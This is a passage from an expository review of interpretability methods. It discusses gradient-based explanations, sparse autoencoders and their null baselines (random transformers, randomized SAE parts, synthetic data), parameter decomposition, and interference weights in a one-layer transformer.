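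Better-looking gradients may not require a large loss of accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against very small changes to the input produced meaningful gradients and kept accuracy close to normal, although the networks were not very robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with an independent estimate of how the probability of an image changes as its pixels change. On small ImageNet pictures, agreement was highest at intermediate robustness, and both agreement and accuracy fell in excessively robust networks.

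### Applying these constraints to language models

The experiments above used images or tables, where the inputs have fixed units. A language model's input is a list of tokens, so a slope penalty has to use their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. In a pre-norm transformer, multiplying everything that writes to the residual stream by 100, including the embeddings, leaves the outputs unchanged but divides their slope with respect to the embeddings by 100. A penalty on that slope can therefore approach zero without any change in the model's behaviour. Measuring changes to an embedding relative to its size prevents this.

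The logit loophole exists in a standard language model without any added components. Adding the same vector to every row of the final vocabulary-scoring matrix shifts all the logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged. This shift can arbitrarily change an explanation of why the model gave "Juana" a high logit, but it cannot change an explanation of why "Juana" scored higher than "Kristi".

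Written explanations have the same problem, because a model rewarded for giving the same reason when a question is rephrased can succeed by always giving a stock reason. Suppose it refuses a loan and cites the applicant's debts, however the application is worded. To test whether the reason is faithful, a researcher can lower the debts, keep everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. The researcher should also change facts the model did not cite, such as length of employment, because the stated reason is incomplete if the decision also depends on them.

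## Sparse decompositions fitted to trained models, tested against random baselines

Models trained to be sparse need more computation or perform worse than ordinary ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids these problems because researchers fit it to the activations of a trained model without changing the model. Of the sparsity methods meant to make models interpretable, researchers have so far applied only SAEs to frontier models.

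However, the sparsity constraint then applies to the autoencoder, not the model. Training an SAE makes its features sparse, but does not ensure that the model computes with them. An SAE could therefore be sparse, reconstruct the activations well and still reveal little about what the model learned.

### Scaling to GPT-4

The largest SAEs with published details date from 2024. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 16 million features, trained at OpenAI on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Anthropic had trained one with 34 million features, but only 12 million were still in use at the end. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features in OpenAI's tests stopped firing during training. OpenAI reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that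 trains inactive features to explain the remaining error.

OpenAI's SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a TopK rule, which avoids shrinkage and sets the number of active features directly. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than ReLU with an L1 penalty, and its advantage grew with the number of features. TopK did about as well as the gated design.

The reconstruction error follows a regular pattern. Let n be the number of features and K the number active on each token, and divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. For GPT-4, the fitted law is

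error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

With K = 32, increasing n from 16,384 to 131,072 lowers the predicted error from 0.51 to 0.42. The second term does not depend on n, so the error cannot fall below about 0.20 no matter how many features the SAE has. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need more features to reach the same error.

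How good a reconstruction looks depends on the metric. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-feature reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the benefit those activations provide over setting them to zero. But it also raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

Reconstruction and sparsity together also fail the any-model test. As Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited features could assign one to every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature but reveal no structure. Researchers therefore use further tests, such as whether a description of a feature predicts when it fires.

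### Features in transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such a test on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs with 32 active features on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
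- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each weight matrix, in one version with the embeddings also replaced and in another with them kept
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears

They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE with an automated interpretability test like the one used on the Sparse Transformer's neurons, using a 70-billion-parameter language model as the judge. Only the control scored close to chance. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores for trained and random transformers were similar.

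Random weights preserve more structure than one might expect. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse features remain after multiplication by W, but their directions become WD. A random transformer also gives the word "dog" the same embedding every time, so an SAE can find a feature for "dog" in it. The control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues show in small examples that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

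Other measurements did distinguish trained transformers from random ones. One was token entropy, which is low when a feature fires on only a few distinct tokens. It rose with depth in trained transformers but stayed lower in random ones, where features at every layer mostly responded to particular tokens. Every SAE in this comparison had the same number of active features, so sparsity alone can't explain the difference. Heap and colleagues consider the measure preliminary, because a feature that fires on many tokens isn't necessarily abstract.

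An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer transformers also found that interpretability scores separated trained models from random ones. Among Pythia models, the gap was wider in the smallest than in the largest. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from models with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that the kind of data matters, because a rare word is already a sparse feature of the text, so a random network can pass it on, but a useful chess concept such as a fork does not necessarily appear sparsely in the moves.

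### Autoencoders with random parts

A second null baseline keeps the trained language model but randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had a fixed random decoder, so its feature directions were not learned. The second had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust a feature's threshold but not the direction that activates it. The third had a nearly fixed decoder, whose directions each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

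They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma, using 73,728 features, of which an average of 160 are active per token. Explained variance is one minus the normalised reconstruction error.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
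| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the best one or five features, as in the tests of neurons inside experts. Random guessing would score 0.50. A large dictionary raises the score even if its directions are random, because some of its 73,728 features will track the concept by chance, as in the dead salmon study.

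Causal editing tests whether changing a model's features alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer for which language people speak there. The score averages the rate at which edits change the intended fact and the rate at which they preserve the others.

Automated descriptions of features scored 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, each from a single training run. The headline comparisons also look very close for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but they combine different baselines. The probing figure comes from the fixed decoder and the editing figure from the nearly fixed one. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every test.

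Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, across both models and two SAE designs. The trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-feature probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three runs per condition, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

In some settings, the editing test also provides little evidence about the baselines, because none of the SAEs edited facts well. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, since it preserves every other fact but never changes the intended one. In Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between about 0.48 and 0.53.

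Training can still change the nearly fixed decoder substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A random direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any direction could match an arbitrary true feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this does not rule out partial matches. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a learned part of only about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With a completely fixed decoder, it fell to 0.55.

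All three versions also train their other parts on activations from a model that has learned a great deal. The experiment shows that an SAE can score well on these tests with poorly chosen directions or triggers, but not that it would score as well on activations with no structure to find.

### A test with known features

Researchers can check SAEs directly on artificial data, where they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues gave 3,200 true features random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had the same number of features and a target of 20 active at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

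When all the true features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features across inputs, found three of the 3,200. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

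Real features vary greatly in frequency, so a second test used frequencies from about three in a million to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, however rarely it occurs. Given the distribution of frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses most of the features can therefore still describe much of what happens on a typical input. But it would be a poor tool for finding a rare behaviour, which might be what a safety researcher is looking for.

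TopK's success may not carry over to language models, because on Gemma its restricted versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. The share of true features that TopK recovers also depends on K. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a synthetic experiment with 128 true features in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50.

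### When the sparsity target is too low

If an SAE may use too few features, its best strategy is to mix them. Suppose true features A and B are perpendicular and have size 1, and A is active on 80% of the inputs that contain B. An SAE that can use two features per input can give each its own direction and rebuild both perfectly. Now suppose it may use only one, and always uses its feature for B on these inputs. If that feature adds B alone, the average squared error is 0.8, because A is missing 80% of the time. If it adds B + tA instead, the average error is

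0.8(1 − t)² + 0.2t²

This is lowest at t = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. The mixed feature reduces the error by four fifths, but it no longer represents B alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in trained SAEs. In one experiment, an average of two out of five true features were active. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average, and training moved it away from that solution. Four learned features each acquired a component of the fifth true feature, with which they were correlated. With negative correlations, the components were negative too. In an SAE of a language model, a feature for French poetry could therefore also contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

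A larger experiment had 50 true features, 11 of them active on average. With L0 set to five, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, so they would reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many stayed correct, whereas setting it to five affected all of them.

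Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 in real models by measuring how strongly the directions of features that should be inactive align with ordinary activations. Mixing increases this alignment. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, alignment rose sharply when L0 fell below roughly 200, and probing also worked best near that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure isn't a perfect guide, and a single L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, some features in Gemma seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

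A poor choice of L0 probably does not explain the results with random parts, because Korznikov and colleagues tested values from 80 to 320. The right L0 is also not enough to recover the true features, since three designs failed in their synthetic test even though L0 was exactly right. That test was harder than the one by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which used perpendicular directions, because its 3,200 directions had to overlap in 100 dimensions.

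### Agreement between random seeds

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, two training runs on the same activations should find many of the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that they often do not. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to increase agreement between runs by adding a small squared L2 penalty on the weights of SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-70M. Because the decoder columns had a fixed length, the penalty affected only the encoder, and rescaling the weights between encoder and decoder could not reduce it.

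They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in another run. The penalty raised the shared fraction from under 2% to about 35% of the features that remained in use. Chance cannot explain these matches, since a direction's best match among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.2.

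But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, which makes the percentages misleading. One penalised SAE with 40 active features per token had 1,699 features left, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalised SAE with an ordinary one that had about 1,700 features from the start.

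They also tested steering, adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text. A language model judged whether the text became more related to the feature's description. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, although the average interpretability score hardly changed. These rates count only features with a valid description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If features without a valid description count as failures, the penalised rate is 8.0%, not much higher than the 6.3% without the penalty.

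Agreement between runs doesn't show that features are real, because the same bias in training could produce the same wrong features every time. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because two runs could find different real features if the model has millions of them and each SAE has room for only a few thousand.

### Practical tests and the case for SAEs

Several groups have tested whether SAE features help with practical tasks, and in 2025 many of the results were negative. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built directly on a model's activations. Jedryszek and Crook report that the SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Wu and colleagues found that even simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results and said it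 was giving SAE research lower priority.

A later test measured how well steering could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. One method adds the difference between the average activations for two groups of text to the model. It scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two best settings used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the SAE may not have caused the whole gap.

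The choice of baseline also explains some of the disagreement about classifiers. One study reported that classifiers using SAE features outperformed those using a model's final-token activations. The apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the classifiers without SAEs a better way of combining activations from all tokens.

Researchers who still use SAEs can reply that these tasks assume someone already knows what to look for. A classifier for flattery requires labelled examples of flattery, while an SAE can suggest a concept nobody had thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can help with exploration even if it is not the best tool for a known task. To test this reply, researchers would need to count the true discoveries and false leads from SAEs and from other methods.

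Another reply is that features carry meaning in groups, so tests of single features are too strict. Five-feature probing gives this some support. In the Gemma layer above, the gap between the trained SAE and the best restricted one grew from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five. Korznikov and colleagues read the small gap as evidence against even the group version of the claim. They also argue that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so a defence based on groups gives up the main use of SAEs.

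Causal tests need care because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. If researchers replace the activations x with an edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE failed to capture. A cleaner edit keeps the error and adds only the change in the features:

x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

Here f and f′ are the feature values before and after the edit. Even if the edit changes the output as expected, the model may not use that direction on its own, as with parasite features.

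Anthropic researchers building on these methods observed that many pairs of connected features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are never active together, and they prefer to trace features' influence one prompt at a time. Their 2026 paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, uses a transcoder to study why the connections are so hard to read.

### A failed metric is different from a missing feature

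If trained and random transformers get the same interpretability score, their features may still differ in ways the score doesn't measure. Both groups that ran the null tests make this distinction. Heap and colleagues say their results do not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features of trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

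Showing that an SAE missed features requires a list of the features it should have found. The synthetic tests had such a list, and so did the comparison with known neurons in the Sparse Transformer. In both cases, SAEs reconstructed the activations well but missed many features or found only rough versions of them. These results give good reason to doubt that a typical SAE finds a large model's features completely and accurately. Nobody has a complete list of GPT-4's features, so the fraction its SAE found is unknown.

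There is also evidence that SAEs find structure learned in training. Token entropy rises with depth only in trained transformers, and fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in every comparison. Even if the average score is uninformative, an individual feature can be well supported if its description predicts new examples and editing the feature has the specific effect expected. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure.

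### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not the computation that produced them. Parameter decomposition applies sparsity to the weights instead. As the Transformer Circuits Thread paper describes it, the original method writes a trained network's weights as a sum of components and imposes three requirements:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
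- Few components should be active on any one input.
- Each component should be simple, involving few weight matrices and having low rank.

A small example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2, and only one input is nonzero at a time. Treating the whole layer as a single component satisfies the first two requirements, but that component has rank 2. Splitting it into "multiply the first input by 3" and "multiply the second by 2" gives two components of rank 1, only one of which is needed on each input.

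A loophole remains because adding any component C together with its opposite, −C, leaves the sum unchanged. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a later version, estimates how much each component matters by removing components at random. This exposes such pairs, just as it exposes cancelling nodes in a pruned circuit. Some methods also use adversarial ablation to find them.

The components must add up to the real weights, so they cannot form a separate network that merely imitates the activations. This constraint makes the method harder to satisfy vacuously than an SAE, but the sum alone doesn't determine the components, and a person still has to understand them. Researchers have applied the method to small transformers, including GPT-2, far below the scale of the largest SAEs. A natural null baseline would be to decompose a network with random weights and compare how many components it and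 the trained network need on each input.

### Interference between features

The connections between features can be misleading even when the features are perfect. The effect of one feature on another through the residual stream is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Researchers call this dot product a virtual weight because the model does not store it separately.

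Not all virtual weights can be useful. Suppose each of 4,096 features should affect only its own output token. The matrix of virtual weights would then have 4,096 nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank would be 4,096. But if the residual stream has 256 dimensions, the rank can be at most 256, so many of the other entries must also be nonzero. These unwanted entries are called interference weights.

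The Transformer Circuits Thread study used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. A transcoder replaced the feed-forward layer with 4,096 features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

For example, the largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output supports the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", other parts of the model counteract this weight, so the model can still predict "E". Someone reading only the weights would have concluded that the model had learned a strange rule.

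The study used two measurements to separate such weights from useful ones. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when a weight is removed. It directly tests whether the weight is useful, but it is expensive to compute. Effectiveness is cheaper and measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average over inputs of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and Varₚ is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weight's effectiveness on that input is half that, 0.125. For a token with a probability of 0.01%, the effectiveness is about 0.00005. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, so this measure avoids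 the logit loophole that affects gradient explanations.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its usefulness. Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size, although for some features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights were also helpful. Effectiveness did better. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while in the middle of the range helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. (A nat is the standard unit of loss, and this model's training loss was about 3.33.)

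The remaining model was still far from readable, with about 50 million weights (15% of 331 million) for a one-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so keeping all the helpful weights and no others would still leave a dense network. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also doesn't account for the effect of removing many weights together.

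The researchers suspect that solving this requires changing the features themselves, and that no better way of ranking weights would be enough. Some of the transcoder's features were still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too. A model may also need fewer connections when described in broader terms, such as parts of speech instead of individual tokens. Another approach builds sparsity into the decomposition by training transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones.
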